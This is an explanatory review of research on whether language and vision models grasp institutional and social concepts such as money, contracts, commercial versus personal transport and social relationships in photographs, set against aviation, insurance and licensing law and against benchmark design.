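Guala and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Noyes, Keil and Dunham as showing that children of elementary-school age understand that institutional objects depend on a community's rules and practices. The same study found that people think a dollar bill can buy things because of its current position in society, whereas a hammer works because of its physical structure. In later work, Noyes and Keil found that people also relied more on collective recognition than on function when deciding whether some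 individuals made up a group. It is therefore worth checking whether a model knows that money would stop working if everyone stopped accepting it, but this knowledge would put the model at roughly the level of a schoolchild, far from understanding a mortgage.

Differences in people's expertise complicate the comparison between language models and people. *Is justice grounded?* (Villani et al., 2021) examined how expertise shapes people's representation of institutional concepts. Guala and colleagues cite this work and an earlier experiment on marriage as some evidence that people classify institutional objects in broadly the same way as ordinary artefacts.

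If lawyers and laypeople represent "contract" differently, a model cannot match both. A lawyer might think first of offer and acceptance, and a tenant of a signature and an unreturned deposit. Statutes and judgments in the training data would make a model's representation more like the lawyer's, while novels and forum posts would make it more like the tenant's. Researchers who report that a model is "unlike people" therefore need to specify which group they compared it with.

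### The words that come to mind

Psychologists also study concepts by asking people to list whatever a word brings to mind. Such lists are evidently a poor guide to what people think makes something money. Guala and colleagues asked 195 people to list three properties of money each. Being a medium of exchange came up 75 times, "paper" 68 times and "green" 54 times, and overall, people listed physical properties 38% more often than social ones. But when other participants were asked whether money has each property by virtue of being money, they agreed 96% of the time for being a medium of exchange and 61% of the time for being green.

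Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave listing tasks of this kind to 21 language models. Grounding links a word to what it is about through perception, action, feeling or social practice. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

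One experiment repeated a German study of abstract nouns, using English translations of 293 of them. For each noun, a model listed four associations, situations or properties. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then sorted every answer into one of four categories: things people experience with their senses ("hug"), relations between people ("friends"), internal states ("joy") and purely verbal associations ("sun").

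This gave each noun a profile, such as half internal states and half verbal associations. For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues checked whether the nouns that drew many answers of that kind from people also drew many from the model. They measured this with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, and averaged it over the four categories. An r of 1 means that two sets of numbers have a perfect positive linear relationship, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

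The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reached only about 0.37, while Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two groups of people would reach 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26. Size did not help, as the small Qwen3 8B almost tied for first place and the much larger Gemma 3 27B came last. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did, and their answers were more like one another's than like people's.

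In a second experiment, the task was to give five clues that would let a partner guess the word, and the categories were different. On the 236 abstract words, the best model reached 0.33 according to the main text and 0.36 according to an appendix, compared with 0.91 for people.

### How much the gap means

Part of the gap may come from the method. The first experiment compares German speakers with models given English translations, and a word's associations can change in translation. The model that sorted the answers agreed with a human expert 67% of the time, compared with 77% between two people in the original study. This lower agreement probably matters less than it seems, because sorting three models' answers by hand changed their average r by only about 0.01.

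The human figures of 0.97 and 0.91 are also hard for a model to match because they compare the averages of two groups of people. A single person's answers would match the group average less well, and ten runs of one model are arguably more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. Running a small model 100 times instead of ten barely improved its score, which suggests that repeated runs cannot reproduce the variety of a group.

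In Chlapanis and colleagues' results, the models fell well short of people on both concrete and abstract words, though the gap was smaller on concrete ones. The best model reached 0.53 on concrete words, while people were above 0.9. These figures don't fully support the researchers' description of the gap as specific to abstract concepts.

The study does not report results for institutional words separately. The closest category is relations between people, where the three leading models matched the human pattern more closely than in any other category, with r between 0.36 and 0.40. Neither people nor models gave many answers in this category.

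A low score on a listing task does not show that a model misunderstands a word. A law professor who responded to "contract" with "offer", "acceptance", "consideration" and "breach" would also give answers unlike most people's. A model that listed "exchange", "value" and "debt" for "money" would match people's lists less closely than one that listed "green", but its answers would be closer to what people consider central to money.

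The missing emotional associations could still affect how well a model helps people. Someone who associates "debt" with shame may realise sooner why a tenant has stopped opening the landlord's letters. A model that associates the word mostly with "loan" and "interest" could give the tenant correct legal advice that they are too frightened to use.

### Rating words on request

The models did far better when the question named what to look for. Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate 751 English nouns on 14 scales, using statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The comparable figure for people is about 0.89 in the paper's main text and 0.78 in its appendices. The best models have nearly caught up with people only if the lower figure is right.

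Even small models did fairly well on the social scale. Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model overall, reached 0.58 on that scale, but its ratings on the sensory scales were essentially unrelated to people's (−0.09). Gemma 3 27B reached 0.83 on the social scale and 0.70 on the sensory ones. Models seem to need less capacity to learn which words are social than to learn what things look, feel or taste like.

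Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for internal features in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They went about it as follows:

1. They collected 426 nouns that people had rated as strongly sensory, emotional, social or abstract.
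2. For each noun they had another model write ten sentences ending in that word, and then removed the word. One sentence describes people jumping out of the dark on a birthday, and the missing word is "surprise".
3. They recorded which features were active just before the missing word, and kept those that responded to at least five nouns of the same kind.
4. They checked whether the activity of these features rose and fell with people's ratings of the 751 nouns in the rating task.

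For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with people's ratings, though these figures are somewhat inflated because each feature was chosen as the best of many candidates. When the researchers fixed the best social feature at a high level in Gemma 3 4B, the share of social answers in the listing task rose by 14.7%, so the feature affects what the model writes. However, it is not specific to social meaning. Many of the features also responded to words outside their category, and one of the social features seemed to be mainly about family relations.

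Together, the listing and rating results suggest that models hold information about the emotional and social side of words that they do not produce unprompted in the way people do. A question such as "Is Tom obliged to return the bicycle?" already mentions the obligation. A model could answer it correctly every time and still overlook the obligation when Tom asks for help selling "some stuff in the garage". Test questions that name a social concept may therefore overestimate how well a model will act on it.

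### Why "contract" may be easier than "rose"

The contrast between social and sensory ratings in small models fits an earlier result about models trained on text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some scales measured how positive, exciting or easy to imagine a word was. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on the first kind of scale, but only 0.35 and 0.57 on the sensory and motor scales.

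The journal version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), added Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and compared the models with individual people as well as with averages. Xu and colleagues found no evidence on any of the seven non-sensorimotor scales that GPT-4 agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The same was true for only four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. They found lower agreement for the other three models on every sensory and motor scale.

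Social words may suit a text-trained model better than words for physical things. Someone who has only read about roses has never smelled one or touched its petals and thorns, so they lack part of what most people know about roses. People don't learn what a contract is from its smell or feel, and they make and dispute many contracts in writing.

But this is an inference from the study, since none of its scales measured how social a word is. Abstractness by itself does not seem to help. The 2023 preprint reported slightly lower agreement for abstract words than for concrete ones, and the journal version found no credible overall effect of concreteness. If "contract" is easier than "rose", the reason is probably the kind of knowledge involved.

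The advantage may also be shrinking. In Chlapanis and colleagues' rating task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on the sensory scales and 0.79 on the social one. Learning from images may have helped. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, whose training included images, improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on scales related to vision, although OpenAI has disclosed too little about the two models to rule out other causes. Movement remains difficult, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on the scale for self-motion.

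Matching people's ratings is weak evidence of understanding. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead. The models' ratings are therefore predictions of what people would say. The human ratings are also public, so some of them may have been in the training data.

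More importantly, the scales do not measure knowledge of the rules behind a word. A model could rate "marriage" as positive, emotional and social, just as people do, and still classify two actors as married because they performed a wedding on a film set. Likewise, a person can know that "mortgage" is an unpleasant word related to houses without knowing what the bank may do if the payments stop.

### Defining a concept and using it

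When people can define a concept correctly, that is often good evidence that they understand it. If a student can explain clearly what a haiku is, a teacher will usually assume that the student can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption may fail for language models.

One formal account starts with the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People hold only a limited set of interpretations, F_h, because they tend to misunderstand concepts in systematic ways. For example, someone who thinks that contracts must be in writing will misjudge every binding spoken contract, so one well-chosen question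 can expose the mistake.

An examiner can therefore rely on a "keystone", a minimal set of questions S that people answer entirely correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. Formally, if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*. But a model's interpretation might lie outside F_h, so it could agree with f\* on every question in S and differ elsewhere in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. For example, a model might say that spoken contracts can bind people, then accept one spoken agreement and reject another for no relevant reason.

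To look for such cases, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined a concept, then judged whether examples fitted it, wrote an example under certain constraints, and edited examples to make them fit or not fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists judged whether posts from a Reddit forum about overreacting showed particular biases.

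The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Their "potemkin rate" for judging examples was 0.55, which means they got about 27% of these questions wrong. The researchers doubled the error rate because guessing would be right half the time, so a rate of 1 means no better than chance. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

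In another test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2% of the time. They also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. One example involves kinship, the closest the paper comes to a social status. A Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not accept its own answer.

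The argument depends on the claim that people who can define these concepts would not make the same mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues support it with examples of errors they think no such person would make, but they did not give the tasks to a comparison group. The claim is plausible for rhymes but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which people can define and still miss in a stranger's account of an argument. Law exams include problem cases partly because students can recite a rule and then misapply it.

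Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a harder keystone, which required correct judgements of several examples as well as a definition. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples. This helps to answer the objection that definitions are too easy, but it does not show that people would do better.

A failure to apply a concept may also be a slip. People who know the rules of chess sometimes attempt an illegal move, and nobody concludes that they have a non-human understanding of chess. Repeating a task and looking for a pattern in the errors would help separate slips from misunderstandings. The self-contradictions are harder to dismiss as slips, but a model that rarely contradicts itself can still fail to apply a concept. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, yet it failed more than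 half of the editing tasks for concepts it had defined correctly.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail. They also don't directly measure how models handle social concepts, since none of the 32 is an institution. But the method could easily be extended to them. For example, a tester could ask a model to define a commercial journey, judge whether particular trips are commercial, invent a commercial trip, and then change one fact so that the trip is no longer commercial.

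## Commercial and personal transport

A tester who asks a model whether a trip is commercial needs a definition to grade the answers, and the law has several. These depend mostly on whether passengers pay, whether the driver offers rides to the public, and what the trip is for. Licences mainly affect whether a commercial trip is legal. An observer can rarely tell any of this by looking at the vehicle.

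### The four elements of common carriage

American aviation law has one of the clearest tests. A common carrier transports members of the public for payment and has to meet stricter safety rules than a pilot who takes a few friends flying. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out four elements in *Private Carriage Versus Common Carriage of Persons or Property* (1986), also known as *AC 120-12A*, which it still listed as active in March 2026. A common carrier:

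1. holds out, or makes known, a willingness to
2. transport people or property
3. from place to place
4. for compensation.

This fits Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C" quite well. X is anyone whose conduct has all four elements, Y is a common carrier, and C is American aviation. The status brings duties, such as obtaining an operating certificate and following its terms. The document is guidance that does not bind the courts, but Aviation Week's *A Federal Court Decision on Illegal Charter* reports that a federal appeals court used the same four elements to judge an illegal charter flight.

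Holding out is the least visible element. A pilot can do it by advertising or through an agent, and is still holding out even if they turn away the occasional customer. Carrying a few selected customers under long-term contracts is private carriage even though they pay, but a pilot with too many such contracts may appear willing to fly anyone. In one of the FAA's examples, a pilot provided "free" flights for a hotel or casino, which asked passengers for a nominal sum for gifts and gratuities. A model that relied on the word "free" would misclassify these flights, which were common carriage because the passengers came from the general public and the nominal sum was compensation.

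Purpose can also matter. When it is doubtful that a flight is for hire, a test quoted in the FAA's *AirPooler Determination* (2014) is whether the carriage is merely incidental to the person's other business or is itself a major enterprise for profit. If a surveyor takes a client along to inspect a site, the carriage would probably be incidental.

### Sharing the cost of a flight

Flights where the passengers only share the costs are harder to classify. The D.C. Circuit's *Flytenow, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2015) concerned a website where private pilots posted planned flights and other people could join by paying a share of the expenses. Private pilots generally may not accept compensation, but one of seven exceptions lets a pilot share the cost of fuel, oil, airport charges and aircraft rental if she pays at least an equal share. The FAA also requires the pilot and her passengers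 to have a genuine common purpose for the trip.

Flytenow argued that money paid under this exception was not compensation, so the fourth element was missing and its pilots were not common carriers. The court rejected this because compensation is still compensation when an exception permits it. It also found that the pilots were holding out a service to the public, since anyone could join the website by filling in a form. The pilots would therefore have needed commercial licences. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Flytenow's appeal, according to ABA Journal's *Flight-sharing company Flytenow's appeal rejected by Supreme Court*.

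Pilots can still invite a limited group to share a flight, and the court thought an email among friends was unlikely to count as holding out. Two flights with the same pilot, aircraft, route and payment could therefore differ in legal status only because the pilot had offered one of them on an open website. The court thought this difference was justified because strangers might assume that a pilot who offers flights to the public has a commercial pilot's experience and credentials.

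### Uber as a transport service

In *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union classified a company's service rather than a single trip. A Barcelona taxi drivers' association had sued Uber in 2014 because neither Uber nor its non-professional drivers had the licences that the city's taxi rules required. If Uber only connected people online, EU rules on electronic commerce or services would protect it, and the Spanish court could not treat its conduct as unfair competition.

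The EU court decided that Uber provided "a service in the field of transport". Drivers and passengers needed its app, and Uber had decisive influence over the drivers' working conditions. Member states were therefore free to regulate the service themselves.

After the ruling, national courts had to treat Uber's service as transport, although the cars in Barcelona looked the same as before. A model trained on text from before the ruling could at best have predicted this outcome. A question about Uber would be a poor test of whether a model trained on later text can apply the court's reasons to an unfamiliar company, because the model could simply repeat the outcome.

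### What motor insurance excludes

Insurers have their own reasons for separating commercial from personal driving, since they set premiums according to how they expect people to use their cars. A standard American policy form, which Insurance Journal's *Drivers at Risk* (2020) quotes, excludes liability while someone is using the car as a "public or livery conveyance". PropertyCasualty360's *Public or Livery Conveyance* (2021) explains that this means a vehicle that the driver hires out indiscriminately to the public, such as a taxi. The exclusion does not apply to car pools that share expenses or to volunteer and charitable driving. Many policies use different wording, as Wilson points out in *Does a Personal Auto Policy Cover Food Delivery?*

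The standard wording also excludes any use of the car by someone logged in to a ride app as a driver, even with no passenger. Someone who drove to the shop for milk with the app still on could therefore lose their cover. NAIC (2023), the association of American state insurance regulators, divides app-based driving into waiting for a request, going to collect the passenger and carrying the passenger. It describes the point at which a driver starts operating for hire as a significant concern.

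The exception for shared expenses also has limits. Claims Journal (2014) reports a case about a reimbursement system that could pay drivers more than their costs. The court held that the exception does not apply to a driver who receives more than reimbursement.

Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988* contains a version of this exception. A trip with paying passengers can count as private use for compulsory insurance, even if the policy excludes carrying people for hire. The car must not be adapted to carry more than eight passengers, the fares must not exceed the running costs (including an allowance for depreciation and wear), and the driver and passengers must have arranged the payment before setting off.

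American aviation law treats a shared fuel bill as compensation that is sometimes allowed, whereas British insurance law can treat the trip as private. Whether a shared-cost trip is "commercial" therefore depends on the country and the legal purpose, such as insurance or licensing.

### One route, four rides

The category can change while the driver, car and route stay the same. In an invented example, Joan drives from a hospital in England to her village, and the trip costs her £6, including wear on the car. For the first three rides, her ordinary insurance policy covers social, domestic and pleasure use and excludes carrying people for hire.

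| Ride | Facts that differ | Category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | Joan takes her neighbour Colin home for nothing | Personal | Her ordinary policy covers the trip |
| Shared fuel | Colin agrees beforehand to pay £3 | Private use for insurance | Her ordinary policy still covers the trip |
| Unlicensed fare | Joan advertises lifts at the hospital and charges a stranger £15 | Commercial | The policy's exclusion applies, and she needs a licence she does not have |
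| Taxi driver's child | Joan is now a licensed taxi driver, the car is a licensed taxi, and she takes her son home for nothing | Personal | The trip is not for hire, but the taxi licensing rules still apply to the car |

Payment alone does not take the second ride out of the private category. If Colin paid £10, the fare would exceed the running costs and the statutory protection would no longer apply. The protection would also not apply if Joan and Colin agreed on the £3 only on arrival, so even the timing of an agreement can matter. Losing the protection would not automatically make the trip commercial, since that would depend on other parts of the law.

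The third ride is commercial even without a licence, because Joan is carrying a stranger for profit after offering lifts to the public. A licence would make the same ride legal. Driving on a British road without the required insurance is also an offence, so the exclusion in her policy could have consequences even if she never had an accident.

By the fourth ride, the car has a sign on its roof and Joan's son is sitting in the back, but he is not paying and she has not offered the trip to anyone else. The car is still a taxi, because it keeps that status when its owner is off duty. In 2014, only licensed drivers could drive licensed taxis in England and Wales outside London, even privately. If Joan's unlicensed husband had collected the boy under those rules, the trip would have been just as personal but illegal. According to a briefing note from Cheltenham Borough Council (2014), the Law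 Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, recommended allowing such private use. To understand the example, a model would have to track the status of the driver, the car and the trip separately.

### How taxi markings can hide failure

A system could ignore nearly all of this and still do well on a test made up mostly of typical cases. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 rides, half of them commercial and half personal. These figures are invented:

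| | Taxi markings | No taxi markings |
|---|---|---|
| **Commercial** | 450 | 50 |
| **Personal** | 25 | 475 |

The 50 unmarked commercial rides might be in private hire cars or in cars like Joan's on her third ride. The 25 marked personal rides are in off-duty taxis. A system that answers "commercial" whenever it sees taxi markings and "personal" otherwise gets 450 + 475 = 925 rides right (92.5%). It misclassifies all 75 rides in which the car's appearance doesn't match the ride's status.

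Common ways of breaking down the score would not reveal the problem, because the resulting figures look respectable. The system is right in 450 of its 475 "commercial" answers (about 95%) and 475 of its 525 "personal" answers (about 90%).

Suppose a second system classifies rides by payment and purpose but makes mistakes on 8% of rides of every kind. It scores 92%, slightly below the first, although it gets 69 of the 75 divergent rides right. Someone choosing by overall score would pick the first system, which relies only on what taxis look like. If each cell of the table had 250 rides instead, the first system would score 50%, the same as guessing, and the second would still score 92%.

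### Vehicle labels that depend on use

Some familiar image labels mix what a vehicle looks like with what people use it for. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and test image classifiers, has categories for taxis, police vans and school buses alongside convertibles and minivans. A convertible is defined by its folding roof, but a van is a police van because a police force operates it, and many forces also have unmarked ones.

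If a family buys an old yellow school bus and turns it into a camper, a classifier may still label it "school bus". A person labelling the photograph might do the same, and the classifier's mistake would then count as correct. Testing whether the classifier recognizes more than appearance would require labels based on registration or trip records.

Sometimes even the vehicle's record would not be enough, because licensing can depend on the occasion for which the vehicle is hired. In 2014, a car hired with a driver for a wedding in England or Wales did not need a private hire licence, but the same car hired for a school prom generally did. A photograph of a white limousine would not be enough to tell which rule applied, though a bride getting out of it would strongly suggest a wedding.

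### Telling paid drivers from their movements

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2017), in *Ridesourcing Car Detection by Transfer Learning*, tried to identify private cars that regularly carried paying passengers for services such as Uber and Didi. They did not use photographs or descriptions of the cars. Their system worked only from records of where each car had been and when, and it predates today's language models. It learned in two stages:

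1. A classifier called a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned to distinguish taxis from buses by features such as how far they drove each day and how much of the city they covered. Wang and colleagues then applied it to private cars, on the assumption that a car that moves like a taxi probably carries paying passengers.
2. The cars it classified most confidently became training examples for a neural network, which received each car's movements as a picture of the city, with lighter squares where the car had spent longer. The two classifiers then took turns adding confident answers to the training examples until there were no new ones to add.

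Wang and colleagues used the movements of about 10,000 cars over seven working days. On 600 test cars, the system reached 85% accuracy, about the same as systems trained on labelled examples of such cars. Human labellers decided the correct answers by majority vote, so this figure measures agreement with people's judgement rather than with records of who had paid.

The result suggests that paid driving leaves a pattern that a machine can detect without information about licences or fares. This fits Guala and Hindriks's view of institutions as patterns of behaviour better than Searle's. But the system detects the pattern across a car's whole week, so it cannot identify whether a particular trip was commercial. It would classify Joan's drive home with her son the same way as the rest of her day. It might also misclassify a sales representative who drives all over the city as a paid driver.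 Wang and colleagues wanted to help regulators find unauthorised drivers in particular, which would still require someone to check licences.

### Right of way in Lima and New York

In driving, current vision-language models have to deal with other social statuses, such as right of way, which traffic rules give to one road user over another. A camera can record two cars approaching a junction, but which one has to wait depends on the rules there.

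*Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha et al., 2026) compared ten student drivers from Lima, ten from New York and ten models on 20 five-second dashcam clips, half from each city. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plus eight smaller open models such as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B. Each person and model answered 20 questions about every clip, including which vehicle had right of way and whether anyone was breaking traffic rules.

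Cespedes and colleagues measured how similar the answers were instead of marking them right or wrong. For one measure, another model, Qwen3-4B, scored pairs of answers from −2 (direct contradiction) to 2 (strong agreement). Agreement between people and models averaged 0.218 across the factual, hypothetical and reasoning questions, but fell to −0.004 after the researchers removed the two models related to Qwen3-4B. The Gemini models agreed with people more than the open models did (0.36 against −0.04). The city in the clip made no significant difference to these scores.

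These scores do not show how often the models understood right of way. Cespedes and colleagues give no separate result for that question, and they chose the 20 clips from a set of 200 because the models disagreed most about them. They also told the models to use only visible evidence when answering the reasoning questions, which is awkward for right of way because it depends on a traffic code that the clips do not show.

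In a New York clip, a Gemini model replied that vehicles on the intersecting street had right of way because the light facing the camera car was red. The model had hallucinated the traffic light. It applied a correct rule, that cars facing a red light have to wait, to a brute fact it got wrong. A test that marked only the final answer would not distinguish this mistake from ignorance of the rule.

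The opposite problem appears in a clip from Lima, where a man with a guitar and several street vendors are in the road. Two people and Cosmos-Reason2-8B all answered that someone was breaking the rules. One person cited performing and selling in the road, the other cited walking in it, and the model's answer cited crossing away from a crosswalk. Qwen3-4B's instructions were to give the top score whenever two answers reached the same core conclusion, so answers based on different rules could count as strong agreement.

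In another Lima clip, one participant judged it safe for pedestrians to cross, but said that they ought to use the crosswalk and that people in Peru rarely follow such rules. A driver has to know both the rule and whether people are likely to obey it, and it could be dangerous for a self-driving car to confuse the two.

### A test that would isolate the distinction

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cespedes and colleagues isolate the difference between commercial and personal trips. A test could do so with pairs of short descriptions, like those of Joan's rides, that separate a trip's status from its appearance. It could also specify the country and the legal question. In one pair, Colin's £3 contribution becomes a £15 fare from a stranger. In another, Joan takes her son home in an unmarked car, and then in a taxi with a roof sign.

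The model would get a point only if it answered both halves of a pair correctly, so guessing would score about 25%. A system that relied on taxi markings would score zero, because it would give the same answer when the status changed and different answers when the status did not. The tester could then change the law, for instance by abolishing the exception for shared costs, and check whether the model changed its answer for the second ride but not the first.

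A test that uses photographs would also need questions that the picture alone cannot answer. If a picture shows only a marked taxi with a child in the back, the correct reply is that it does not settle whether the trip is commercial. The tester could then add a booking record or a note that the child is the driver's son. Both drivers and insurance lawyers should answer the same questions, since many drivers may not know that agreeing to share costs on arrival can have different consequences from agreeing beforehand.

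The tester could also leave out the words "commercial" and "personal". Joan might tell an AI assistant that she has started advertising lifts at the hospital, and later ask it to renew her car insurance on the same terms as last year. An assistant that applied the distinction unprompted would warn her that the policy does not cover these lifts before renewing it.

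## Social relations and abstract ideas in pictures

A photograph of Joan driving Colin home would look the same whether he was paying her £3, £15 or nothing. If two situations produce the same image but differ in status, a system that works only from the image has to give the same answer to both and will get at least one wrong, even with a better camera or a larger network.

A system can still do well by choosing the most common case. Suppose that 70% of photographs of two people in suits shaking hands show colleagues, 20% show a seller and a customer, and 10% show brothers at a family party. If nothing else in the pictures distinguishes these cases, the best policy is to always answer "colleagues", which is right 70% of the time. The highest possible accuracy for an image I is the largest value of P(s | I), the probability of a status s given that image. A system could reach this limit without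 any knowledge of what a seller owes a customer.

### Cues to a relationship

Most pictures contain more social clues than a single gesture such as a handshake, including uniforms, signs, the setting, people's posture and written labels. How useful a clue is depends on why it is there. A uniform is good evidence of the wearer's job because employers give uniforms to their staff, but it is poor evidence of her relationship to the woman beside her, who may be a customer, a colleague or her sister.

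*From a Social Cognitive Perspective* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists wedding rings and roses as markers of close relationships, and crowns and thrones as markers of authority. Many earlier systems could not use rings as markers because they relied on object detectors that recognised only about 80 kinds of object, which did not include rings.

Other people in the picture can also help identify a relationship. Wu and colleagues give the example of two adults cuddling a child, which suggests that the adults are a couple rather than friends. They call this "transitivity", but a truly transitive relation would guarantee the conclusion, as "taller than" does. Here the adults may not be a couple, since they could be the child's divorced parents, or the man could be an uncle.

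### How annotators told colleagues from customers

The best-known test of this skill is the People in Social Context dataset (PISC), which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Dual-Glance Model for Deciphering Social Relationships*. They collected photographs from social media, search engines and existing image collections, and paid online workers to label each pair of people as friends, family, couple, professional, commercial or no relation. Workers could also say that they were not sure.

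The professional and commercial categories come closest to institutional facts, and the workers received written instructions for telling them apart. A pair was professional if the two people were connected through their professions, such as co-workers, a coach and a player, or a boss and staff. It was commercial if one was paying the other for goods or a service, such as a customer and a salesman or a tourist and a tour guide.

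These definitions overlap. A boss pays staff, and many tennis players pay their coaches, so both pairs would also fit the commercial description. The workers had to follow the examples as well as the definitions. The commercial test is simpler than the legal ones for transport because it depends only on payment, but a still photograph rarely shows payment.

At least five workers annotated each image, and 7,928 people took part overall. By 2018, the dataset had 23,311 images and 79,244 pairs (Li, Wong and colleagues, *Visual Social Relationship Recognition*). If at least 60% of a pair's annotators chose the same relation, the pair counted as "consistent" and received that label. Among consistent pairs, 74.1% to 92.6% of annotators agreed with the label, depending on the relation.

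Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is somewhat ambiguous but visually solvable. The agreement figures are probably too high, because they leave out the pairs the annotators disagreed on most. The researchers also chose relations that were "common in daily life and visually distinguishable", which would rule out landlord and tenant, for example. More importantly, the annotators had never met the people in the photographs, so any mistake they shared would also be in the answer key, as with the school bus that had become a camper.

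The annotators' disagreements turned out to be useful. Standard training treats the majority's answer as simply correct. Li and colleagues instead trained their system to match the division of opinion, using this penalty (leaving out a factor that gives rare relations more weight):

L = −Σ max(q − p, 0)^γ · log p

The sum runs over the relations. For each one, q is the share of annotators who chose it, p is the probability the system gives it, and γ controls how strongly training concentrates on large gaps between the two. The paper sets γ to 1. If four of five annotators choose "friends", q is 0.8. A system that gives "friends" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21, for that relation. At 0.8 the penalty is zero, so training does not push the system to be more certain than the annotators were.

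The system's mean average precision rose from 63.9% to 68.3% with this penalty and the ambiguous pairs added to the training examples. This measure reflects how well a system ranks pairs by their likelihood of having each relation, averaged over the relations. The minority's answers evidently contained information about what the pictures looked like.

### Why commercial pairs are harder to find

Li and colleagues' original system, Dual-Glance, worked in two stages. The first produced an answer from cropped images of the two people, the area containing both, and their positions in the picture. The second adjusted that answer using other regions of the image, giving more weight to those that seemed relevant to the pair.

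The 2018 study used a revised version and a different set of test images, and it also tested the components separately. The figures are recall, the share of pairs with a given relation that the system labelled correctly.

| What the system used | Couple | Professional | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the two people only | 46.3% | 72.1% | 3.5% |
| Cropped images of the two people only | 47.3% | 72.7% | 52.3% |
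| Surrounding regions only | 31.6% | 85.5% | 42.6% |
| Dual-Glance | 54.7% | 82.2% | 58.0% |
| Dual-Glance with an occupation classifier | 55.2% | 87.9% | 61.1% |

The surroundings alone were enough to find most professional pairs, perhaps because an office or a sports field is a strong clue to why people are there. Li and colleagues capped each occupation at 2,000 examples because two of the image collections they used had so many baseball players and skiers. A system that has learned to recognise a baseball field can find many team-mates without having learned anything about employment.

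The setting alone is not enough to identify commercial pairs, because a shop contains colleagues as well as customers. Adding a classifier trained to recognise occupations raised recall for these pairs by about three points, which suggests that cues such as work clothes help a little.

Reddy, Kasera and Thakur (2024), in *GRITv2*, compare results from 2017 onwards. These are four of the systems, all of which had to choose among six options, including "no relation":

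| System | Family | Couple | Professional | Commercial | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Glance (2017) | 68.1% | 76.3% | 70.3% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| GRIT (2022) | 71.9% | 55.5% | 87.7% | 25.7% | 78.3% |
| GRITv2-S (2024) | 72.4% | 60.2% | 83.4% | 40.4% | 80.4% |
| GRITv2-L (2024) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 61.6% | 80.7% |

As in the invented taxi test, comparing only the overall scores would hide large differences in how well the models recognize commercial pairs. GRITv2-L's mean average precision is more than 17 points higher than Dual-Glance's, but its commercial recall is only four points higher. GRIT scored much higher than Dual-Glance overall but found fewer than half as many commercial pairs. The two GRITv2 models have nearly equal overall scores, but their commercial recall differs by 21 points.

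A system may have low recall on commercial pairs even if it can tell them from others. Commercial pairs are rare in the training images, so a system can learn to prefer a more common answer when in doubt. Reddy and colleagues gave rare relations more weight in training for this reason. Recall also does not measure false alarms. An earlier system in their comparison, SRG-GN, found 83.3% of commercial pairs and every couple but only 25.2% of friends, possibly because it gave the other labels too readily.

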